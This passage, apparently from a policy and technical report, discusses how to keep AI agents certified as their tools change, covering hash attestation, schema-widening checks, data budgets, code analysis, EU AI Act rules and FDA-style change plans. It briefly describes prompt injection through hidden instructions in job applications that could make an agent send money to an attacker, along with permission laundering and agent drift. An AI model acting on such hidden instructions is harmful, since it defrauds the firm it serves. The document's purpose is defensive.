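In a test with five agents running on Claude models, the system detected all seven staged attacks, including one that gave an agent an extra tool and one that replaced a tool's code. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, but this is expected because comparing hashes shouldn't raise alarms when nothing has changed. In practice, most unnecessary work would come from harmless changes, because correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's code changes the hash just as adding a shell does.

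Zhou suggests reducing this work with wildcards, such as one that accepts any 2.x release of a search tool, and with short-lived certificates that renew automatically. However, the supplier decides which changes count as a 2.x release, and a certificate can renew automatically after a change that nobody has looked at.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should check permission at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. A credential can establish which agent is making a request, but not whether the person it works for allowed that action. In the shop, a matching hash would confirm that the agent still has its three tools, but the refund test would have to check each refund.

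### Changes behind the same description

For a closed-source tool, Zhou's hash covers only the public description (name, version and schema). If a supplier changes the code on its server but not the description, the hash stays the same.

Zhou acknowledges this gap and suggests replaying the agent's work by running the declared model again on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. Replay can reveal a substituted model, but it would miss the change to the shop's order tool. The new release copies each lookup to the supplier but returns the same order as before, so the model's inputs and outputs don't change.

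Real tools change in ways their descriptions don't reveal. DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 0.22.2 let a call change the database even in that mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five test runs. Anyone who compared only the tool's schema in the two versions would have missed the difference. The version number would have shown that something had changed, but a firm that uses a hosted server has to rely on the version number the server reports.

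Even an accurate version number may not be enough to detect a change in a tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeating identical calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools responded differently than they had at the start, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a recommendation tool's answers can change when its data changes.

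The MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, doesn't help much here. It keeps versions of a server's description, packages and network addresses but not of its tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compares 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers.

### Judging whether a change widens the interface

Comparing the old and new schemas can sometimes show whether an interface has become wider or narrower, which a hash can't do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a user's computer. One update gave its command tool an argument that selects which shell runs the command. Every old call still worked, so programmers would call the update compatible, but a policy written for commands in one shell may not restrict the same text in another.

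They propose that an approval should survive an update only if the new schema allows nothing that the old one didn't. Let π_a[S] be the set of values that argument *a* can take under schema *S*, including "not given". The approval survives a change from *S* to *S′* if

π_a[S′] ⊆ π_a[S]   for every argument *a* that matters.

The test covers every argument by default, but the user's software can exempt harmless ones such as page numbers. The new shell argument fails the test because its only previous value was "not given". An update that makes an optional argument compulsory passes because it only removes a choice.

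Checking arguments one at a time can miss a widening if the schema links them. Suppose a tool requires either an order number or a customer name, and an update drops that requirement. Each argument could already be omitted on its own, but now a call can omit both. When a schema contains such links, the software requires a new approval without evaluating the change.

Ameur and colleagues ran 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, compared successive releases, and found 1,197 changes to tool schemas. In 580 of these, every old call still worked, but 412 of the 580 widened the schema. Many of those widenings were probably harmless, but a manual review found at least 76 that added or widened an argument with real power, such as one that controls where data goes. The researchers also examined eight MCP clients and security scanners. They found none that prompts for new approval when a schema widens,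 though they couldn't determine how two of them behave.

Their rule would have required 645 new approvals for existing tools. Requiring approval after every schema change would have meant 1,197 approvals, or 2,004 if description changes also counted. Requiring it only when old calls stopped working would have meant 617, but would have missed all 412 widenings. Software could therefore catch far more widenings with few extra approvals.

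The central argument has a computer-checked proof, but the program that compares schemas has only been tested. In a benchmark, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes, and the corrected version accepted none. The rule's developers acknowledge that it can't detect new behaviour behind an identical schema.

### Budgets that can only shrink

Instead of examining each change, a firm can choose a rule that stays true when tools change. Jiang and colleagues, who described permission laundering, give each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination combines a type of action with a scope, for example "send to this website" or "write in this folder". When a tool *t* turns the data x₁, …, x_k into an output *y*, the budget of the output is

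B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(x_k),

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have. Before a tool sends data anywhere, the software checks that the destination is in the budget of everything that contributed to the message. An intersection contains only destinations that all its sets share. So however many tools handle the data, they can't restore a destination that one of its sources lacked. Only a signed exception, valid for one use, can override this.

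Suppose the shop gives each order record a budget with two destinations, the customer who placed the order and the payment provider. If the shop then adds the parcel tracker, the software blocks the tracker's first lookup because the courier isn't in the budget. Nobody has to work out how the tracker might combine with the other tools. To allow the lookup, someone has to add the courier to the budget, and that edit shows exactly which part of the data property no longer holds.

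Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. It cut the attacks' success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, depending on the model, and agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used routes the software couldn't fully observe, such as a script saved for later or data passed between shell commands. A shop that gave its agent a shell would therefore lose part of this protection.

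The rule also depends on each tool's manifest, which states what data the tool reads, where it can send data and the budget for its output. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of these manifests.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

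This test may have been small, since the percentages of attacks blocked match 11, 10 and 3 out of 11. Still, the gap between naive and expert manifests is large enough to take seriously, and the naive ones made the agent less useful and less safe. Encouragingly, a checklist achieved most of the benefit.

If a tool has no manifest, the software blocks it when keywords suggest it can send data out. In a test, this check flagged every tool that could send data out, but also many that couldn't. A firm can therefore add tools without manifests and stay fairly safe, but many of those tools won't work until someone writes their manifests.

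The budgets also become stricter than necessary during long sessions. The software can't tell which earlier text influenced a model's latest output, so everything the agent writes after reading a restricted document is restricted too. The false-positive rate on difficult harmless tasks was 45%, and resetting the accumulated restriction between tasks lowered it to 20%.

### Analysing a tool before admitting it

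A program could write part of a tool's manifest by reading the tool's code. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Brown University to do this. It uses static analysis, which examines every path the code could take without running it, to list effects such as reading a file or sending data over the network. In their example, a tool is described only as writing text to a file, but it also sends the text's length to a metrics service. The analysis finds this network connection from the code alone.

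Used alone, the analysis would block many legitimate calls. It can establish that a tool writes files but often not which ones, because the file's location isn't known until the tool is called. Developers therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives limits for that call, such as "write only in the project folder". The analysis then checks that every effect has a sandbox and that the tool can't change the limits. Before each call, the user's software compares the listed effects with a policy.

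Adam and colleagues tried this on one server written in Rust, in three situations that each had an acceptable and a harmful version. The full system made the right decision in all six cases, analysis without sandboxes in five, and a single sandbox around the whole server in three, which was no better than having no protection. Six cases are enough to show that the method can work, but not to estimate how often it would fail.

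The main advantage for re-certification is that a new release requires another run of a program instead of another manual review. If the shop runs its order tool on its own machines, the analysis would list the new upload to the supplier. If the supplier hosts the tool, the shop also needs remote attestation, in which special hardware provides evidence of which program a distant computer is running. Adam and colleagues say a complete system would need this, but their prototype doesn't include it. The supplier would also have to let somebody analyse its code, and has little reason to agree unless customers insist.

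Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse reliably than Rust. The analysis also can't follow data into a database, a shell command or an outside web service. The prototype limits network access by domain, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network without also letting it publish them.

The four methods would respond differently to the shop's five changes.

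| Change | Configuration hash | Schema comparison | Data budgets | Code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a parcel tracker | Detects it | Detects it | Block lookups until someone adds the courier | Lists the upload to the courier |
| The refund limit rises to £500 | Detects it if the hash covers the limit | Detects it if the schema contains the limit | Don't restrict the amount | Finds no new type of effect |
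| The order tool opens any customer's order | Detects it if the hash covers the permission | Misses it unless the schema changes | Can still keep one customer's data from another | Finds no new type of effect |
| The supplier replaces the order tool's code | Detects it if the hash covers the code | Misses it if the schema is the same | Miss a copy made on the supplier's side | Lists the new upload, if the shop can analyse the code that runs |
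| Nobody reads replies before they go out | Misses it | Misses it | Still limit where order data can go | Misses it |

### Authority that shrinks when evidence lapses

When a change voids a certificate, the shop has to stop the agent, or else run it without a valid certificate. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reducing the agent's permissions instead, until they match the evidence that still applies. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

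Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t),

where X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A genuine, unexpired test report is valid evidence, but it is no longer applicable once the supplier has replaced the tool it describes. The software works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, and a policy turns those claims into permissions. The permissions can grow again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a ceiling that the firm sets.

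Suppose the shop's agent sends its own replies and the supplier releases a new order tool. The evidence for the data property no longer applies, so the agent goes back to drafting replies for an employee to send. If the order tool has no access to refund records, refunds can continue. The shop works more slowly while someone examines the new release, but it can keep serving customers. Being able to stay open makes it easier for a firm under commercial pressure to take the lapse seriously.

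Because an agent's actions may wait in a queue, the system also has to cancel old approvals. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. In one example, the software approves a trade under epoch 41, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the trade goes through. This changes the epoch to 42, so the software rejects the old approval when the trade leaves the queue.

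Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading and presents the results as evidence that the software works in that setting. Someone also has to record which evidence depends on which parts of the system. The software can respond when the employee's reviews stop only if the shop has recorded those reviews as a condition for sending replies. The firm also sets its own ceiling and can raise it when customers ask for more.

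### Re-auditing on a schedule

Regular audits can catch changes in behaviour that leave hashes and schemas untouched. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, apply this idea to agents that need to use words such as "high-risk" in the same way. Two agents judge the same set of events, and a term passes the audit if they contradict each other rarely enough. In a simulation, one agent started using a term differently after the audit. Without a repeat audit, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the audit removed the term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but it left the agents with fewer certified terms to use, 3.5 on average instead of 4.4.

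Audits of this kind work best for common failures. By the formula Schoenegger and colleagues use, 52 comparisons without a contradiction are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the agents disagree less than 5% of the time. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 27,000 such comparisons. The shop could run the small test every month, but probably not the large one.

A schedule also leaves gaps. If the shop audits its tools every 13 weeks, a change at a random time goes unexamined for six and a half weeks on average. Past changes are a poor guide to which tools auditors should check more often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. Re-auditing the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few descriptions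 had changed before, and about half of all changes involved servers too new to have a history.

Bharti therefore recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole catalogue at regular intervals. The data cover only the short descriptions in the registry, so they provide little evidence of how often a tool's behaviour changes.

### How often tools change, and what each change costs

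Most servers change less often than the daily rate suggests. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the registry entries that Bharti tracked changed. If a new random set of servers changed each day, about 36% would have changed within a month, but the measured figure was 11.9%. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

Even so, an agent with many tools will rarely go long without a change. If each server has an 11.9% chance of changing its entry in a month, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one change that month is about 32% for an agent that uses three servers and 72% for one that uses ten. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which covers a longer period, found that 32.5% of the tools in its initial sample had changed by the latest version, and developers had withdrawn another 22.1%.

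Popular servers change faster. The 45 packages that Ameur and colleagues sampled from had 1,856 stable releases between January 2025 and September 2026, or about two per package per month.

These methods take little computing time. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. At less than 100 microseconds each, they would take about a twentieth of a second in total. The schema comparison usually takes 22 milliseconds per changed tool and took at most 10.5 seconds, and the data budgets typically add 0.13 milliseconds to a call. Dafny checked even the PocketFlow proofs in seconds.

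Human review takes much longer. Zhou's rules require a person or organisation to authorise every change to an agent's tools. If each of the 520 updates took 15 minutes to review, the shop would need 130 hours a year, or more than three working weeks. That may be a small burden for a bank but not for a shop whose agent saves it a few hours a week.

Better software can remove only part of this work. Besides the 645 new approvals for existing tools, the servers that Ameur and colleagues studied gained 907 new tools, which need approval under every rule they compared. That makes 1,552 decisions over 565 updates, or about 2.7 per update. A firm that refuses new tools by default could avoid 58% of these decisions.

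It could also choose suppliers whose updates require fewer new approvals. The official reference servers in the sample needed 40 new approvals for existing tools over 337 updates, about one for every eight updates. The third-party servers needed 605 over 228 updates, more than two and a half per update. The third-party figure comes from only 15 popular servers, but the difference is large enough to affect how much work it takes to maintain a certificate.

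Each decision is also only as good as the policy behind it. Somebody has to know what the tool does, which data it may receive and which certified property depends on it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing good manifests is the main obstacle to using their system. Adam and colleagues assume that a suitable policy already exists, and suggest that a language model might write one. This could save a lot of time, but somebody would have to check the policy.

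A firm can't avoid the work by refusing every update. If it had stayed on DBHub version 0.22.2, for example, it would have kept a flaw that let its agent change a database even in read-only mode. A sensible rule would be to review updates to existing tools promptly, because they may fix security flaws, and to make new tools wait, because the firm only goes without a feature in the meantime.

For a firm that wants to keep its certificate current, the bottleneck is writing the specifications. This is manageable for three stable tools but much harder for thirty that change often, especially if some are hosted by suppliers who won't show their code. Most firms probably never reach this step, because the MCP clients they use seem to accept wider schemas without prompting anyone for approval. If clients did prompt, many users would probably approve, as they do for more than 90% of Claude Code's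 permission prompts. Better tools for writing policies won't help a shop that has already decided to add the parcel tracker whatever the review finds.

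## How law and certification schemes treat an agent that has changed

Regulators can forbid a firm to sell or use an updated product until someone has assessed it, which the technical methods cannot do. To use this power, they need a rule for when an update makes a product a different one. The rule has to exempt small fixes such as corrected typing errors, or firms could not maintain their software, but it has to count enough other changes that the approval still describes the current product.

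### The European Union's test

The EU AI Act takes its rule on changed systems from product safety law. It places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that uses the system in its work is a deployer. Some uses, such as recruitment, make a system "high-risk". Its provider must then meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters, and demonstrate compliance in a conformity assessment.

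*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system reaches the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A change the provider planned for is therefore not a substantial modification, although the system must still meet the requirements.

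An agent's intended purpose includes the uses its provider describes in sales material. A provider that advertises a recruitment agent that can "handle anything a candidate asks" may have given it a wider purpose than the instructions suggest, and would then have more to assess at the start.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current user will keep using it. The article exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. An agent with a fixed model and a growing list of tools isn't obviously learning, so its provider would probably have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition of substantial modification.

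*Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance, which is broader than the definition's wording. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, so a provider could reasonably argue for the definition's narrower reading.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It also decides whether a change it made was substantial, repeats the assessment if so, and declares the result satisfactory, though an authority may later disagree. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but must consider whether enough qualified assessors exist.

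A new assessment can reuse some old test results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. But unlike the proof of the refund ceiling, old test results don't rule out harm that arises only when an agent combines a new tool with an old one.

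None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an old design. This gives the vendor an unusually strong reason to stop adding tools after December 2027, but also a reason to add as many as possible in November 2027.

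### A payment tool for the refund agent

The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definition of an AI system broad enough to cover them. Whether the refund agent is high-risk depends on its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service agents that look up orders and process refunds as high-risk only if a firm integrates them into credit or insurance decisions.

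Suppose the shop adds a tool that lets its agent pay compensation into any bank account. The £50 limit no longer protects the shop's money, because the agent can now pay people by a route that the refund test doesn't check. But the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, either before or after the change. It therefore never needed a conformity assessment, and the rule that requires a new one after a substantial modification doesn't apply.

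Data protection law still applies to the customer records. Users have also had a right since August 2026 to know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Neither rule requires anyone to re-examine the refund ceiling.

The answer would change if the new tool let customers pay in instalments and the agent decided who was creditworthy, because that kind of assessment is on the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A shop that had bought its agent from a vendor would then have to do its own conformity assessment once the duties apply. If the agent only forwarded the application to a bank that made the decision, the shop would have a good case that the agent was still an ordinary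 system.

The compensation tool does not change the agent's legal class, even though it can empty the shop's account. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the shop's own losses mostly fall outside that aim. The instalment tool does change the agent's class, even though it pays out no money.

### A payment tool for a recruitment agent

CERRE's first example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose this system is an agent with three tools, one each for reading applications, recording rankings and drafting invitations. The retailer then connects a payment tool so the agent can reimburse candidates' train fares.

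If the vendor's assessment didn't mention payments, the change was unplanned. It probably also affects compliance. Strangers write the applications, and one of them could hide instructions in a CV. A successful attack could already distort the ranking, and after the change it could also send money to the attacker. The vendor's work on security and risk management didn't cover this, so the retailer probably needs a new assessment.

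A narrower tool might avoid one. If ordinary code pays a fixed fare only after a recruiter confirms that the candidate attended, a hidden instruction can't trigger a payment. The retailer could then argue that the agent's compliance is unaffected, which would give it a legal incentive to choose the more confined design.

If the modification is substantial, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider, because the retailer made the change. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must cooperate. The Omnibus specified that cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and it made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine.

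A vendor of an ordinary system doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly forbidden customers to turn the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of a general-purpose agent could therefore leave a customer to assess it without the vendor's documents. Suppliers of tools for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide. CERRE finds it unclear whether the same sentence would release a vendor from that duty.

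The duty on tool suppliers doesn't apply to those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A retailer that connects an open-source payment server therefore has no right under this rule to be told when the server's code changes. CERRE adds that the Act doesn't appear to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

CERRE also considers several changes to the ranking system that involve no payments.

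| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds analysis of candidates' videos | Likely, if the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
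| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, even though no code changes |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

A new language model leaves the proof of the refund ceiling intact but may still require a new legal assessment, because the law also covers accuracy and bias. A firm's decision to stop having a person check the agent's work may matter legally too, since human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

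### Small updates and connected systems

Rules that require a separate review of each change to each system can miss interactions between systems. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk from an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, so that they go off sooner for high-risk patients and less often falsely for low-risk ones.

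The first vendor then recalibrates its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so the change probably isn't substantial. But the alarm system's vendor validated its product on the old risk scores. If the update moves a patient from high risk to low, the alarm will sound only when the patient's signs are worse than before. The alarm system can become less safe even though nobody has changed it, and each system's own assessment may still be correct.

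Small updates to a single system can also add up. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. This could catch a case where a manager gives an agent access to every customer's orders and separately allows it to send replies that nobody reviews. CERRE warns that the check would add to the compliance burden, and it generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which the report appeared. They would presumably benefit from excluding routine updates, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the report's contents.

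*Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. They are on the Commission's list of planned documents, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. CERRE recommends that they include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and a list of the places where changes occur, including new tools and data sources, weaker safeguards and changes to human oversight. Together, these cover most of the ways in which the refund agent could widen.

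The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a very similar definition and offers a useful model. In its draft guidance on that law, the Commission asks whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Adding an email tool that accepts messages from strangers clearly opens a new route for attackers. Correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description normally has none of these effects.

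General-purpose agents are harder to fit into this system, because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff first ask it to summarise CVs and later use it to compare candidates. It isn't clear when, if ever, the company has turned the assistant into a recruitment system. If the vendor adds tools and planning abilities, the assistant might take part in recruitment without anyone deciding that it should.

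The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would cover agents that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help regulate an assistant that already screens candidates, but it wouldn't create a baseline for judging tools added to the assistant later.

### Behaviour that changes without an update

An agent can also change when nobody updates it. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which candidates the retailer hired and gradually starts to favour applicants from one university, even though its model and three tools stay the same.

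Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This is plausible given the definition of substantial modification, under which the provider has to know whether the new preference is an adaptation it planned for or an unplanned change that affects compliance. A provider that can't trace what changed can't tell which it is, so it has no good basis for claiming that its assessment still describes the agent.

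How many agents this excludes depends on how much tracing is enough. The retailer could run the same 500 invented applications through the agent every month and compare the rankings. That would reveal a growing preference for one university without necessarily explaining it. A provider could reset the agent's notes whenever the rankings moved too far, and argue that the drift stays within limits the provider set in advance. An authority might accept that argument, but no published decision settles the question.

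Confinement wouldn't prevent this kind of drift, because an unfair ranking uses exactly the same tool as a fair one.

Nannini and colleagues nonetheless give practical advice close to that of confinement advocates. They say the provider's basic task is to inventory all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also treat enforcing limits on the agent's permissions outside the language model as a central compliance problem. Their analysis relies partly on draft technical standards, which may change before publication. One of those drafts already flags open-ended code execution as a risk, so a provider that gives its agent a shell should expect to justify it.

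### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of handling products that are expected to change. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can later make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

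Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed test. Under the plan, the company couldn't release a version that finds 90%. It also couldn't use the plan to add treatment recommendations, because the modifications have to stay within the device's intended use.

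The EU has a similar exemption for planned changes, but the provider of a recruitment agent would both write the plan and carry out the assessment that accepts it, whereas an FDA reviewer reads the plan for a device before it goes on sale.

A plan of this kind could cover a good deal of what happens to the refund agent.

| Change | Could the shop plan it in advance? | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
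| Higher refund limit | Yes | The limit stays below a stated maximum and the refund test keeps its running total |
| A parcel tracker | Yes | It sends only an order number and postcode, and only to named couriers |
| A new language model | Yes | Nothing for the ceiling; a fixed set of test conversations for the quality of replies |
| A new release of the order tool | Partly | The schema allows nothing new, and the shop can inspect the code that runs |
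| Nobody reads replies before they go out | Partly | A long enough run of drafts without a correction |
| A shell, a browser or any MCP server the agent chooses | No | Nobody can list the effects in advance |

The parcel tracker would still need a weaker data property, one that allows couriers to receive postcodes. The shop would have to admit this when it first obtained the certificate.

The condition for removing the employee needs the most care. If she has approved 2,000 drafts in a row without a correction, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of drafts need one, assuming she would have noticed any that did. At 1,000 replies a month, that could still mean up to one or two bad replies a month. The evidence applies only to the agent that wrote those drafts, so if the shop later lets the order tool open any customer's order, the count should restart.

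CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan can be hard to test. A plan with ten optional tools covers 1,024 possible products, because the provider can include or leave out each one. An invariance proof would need only ten new cases, but a provider that relies on testing has to test many of the combinations or explain why it doesn't need to. An assessor can't evaluate a plan to add "any tool that customers request", because it doesn't specify the tools.

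Advance approval therefore works best when commercial pressure is most predictable. A shop knows from the first week that customers will ask where their parcels are, so it can plan a parcel tracker before it needs one, but it can't plan for the unexpected requests that make people want a shell.

### Private certificates

Firms whose agents fall outside the high-risk rules can still seek a private certificate, such as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for them. Certification involves an annual audit and technical tests at least every quarter. An agent could gain new tools between tests, so a buyer who relies on the certificate would benefit from a contract that requires the vendor to report them.

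*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a different kind of approval, an "autonomy certificate" issued by a third party. It would state the highest of five levels at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and would need renewal when these change. The levels range from an agent whose user directs the work to one whose user only observes. The certificate would also cover removing the shop's employee, since an agent that sends its own replies has more autonomy than one that drafts them. It is only a proposal for now, and no customer has to ask for one.

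Runtime assurance involves checking a system while it operates as well as before release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety includes it among its principles. It is established in aviation, where an engineer who can't verify a complicated flight controller adds a simple monitor and a simple backup controller, and verifies those instead. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor hands control to the backup. The manufacturer can therefore update the complicated controller without losing the guarantee.

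The shop's refund test is a monitor of this kind. The shop has to revise it when the agent gains a new way of acting, as with Jilk's governor. An engineer would likewise have to revise the aircraft's monitor if someone fitted a new control surface.

### Who pays, and what a lapse costs

The firm that wants the certificate usually pays for it, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system that needs outside assessment can generally choose any of the approved assessors, known as notified bodies, so a provider that expects difficulty with one can go to another.

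In some cases, the Omnibus partly separates who pays the assessor from who controls it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. The Omnibus also creates a category for notified bodies that includes "Agentic AI". But most of the Act's listed uses don't require outside assessment, so notified bodies will assess few agents.

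For most breaches of a provider's duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the firms it supervises until they comply. A company with a turnover of €365 million a year would face up to €50,000 a day.

Small vendors may find it cheaper to risk a fine than to reassess an agent they have changed. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €5 million adds a tool to the recruitment agent it sells. Reassessing the agent would cost €20,000, and the largest possible fine for not doing so is €150,000. If the firm thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €15,000, which is less than the cost of the assessment. At one in five, the expected fine could reach €30,000, and the assessment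 may be worth buying. An order to withdraw the product could cost far more than the fine or the assessment, so the firm's decision may depend mostly on whether it expects the authority to issue one.

The cost of reassessment is also harder for small vendors to recover. If the new tool earns the vendor 10 cents per application, it needs 200,000 applications to recover €20,000. A large vendor might process that many in a week, while a small one might never do so. If one assessment can cover several tools, both have a reason to save up their changes and release them together. Assessors would then have fewer versions to examine, but each would differ more from the last.

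When a private certificate lapses, the consequences depend on the vendor's customers and insurers. A vendor whose largest customer requires AIUC-1 in its contract could lose that customer by failing a quarterly test. The refund shop's customers won't ask to see a certificate, and the AI Act doesn't require one, so any objection to the new payment tool will probably come from the shop's insurer or bank.
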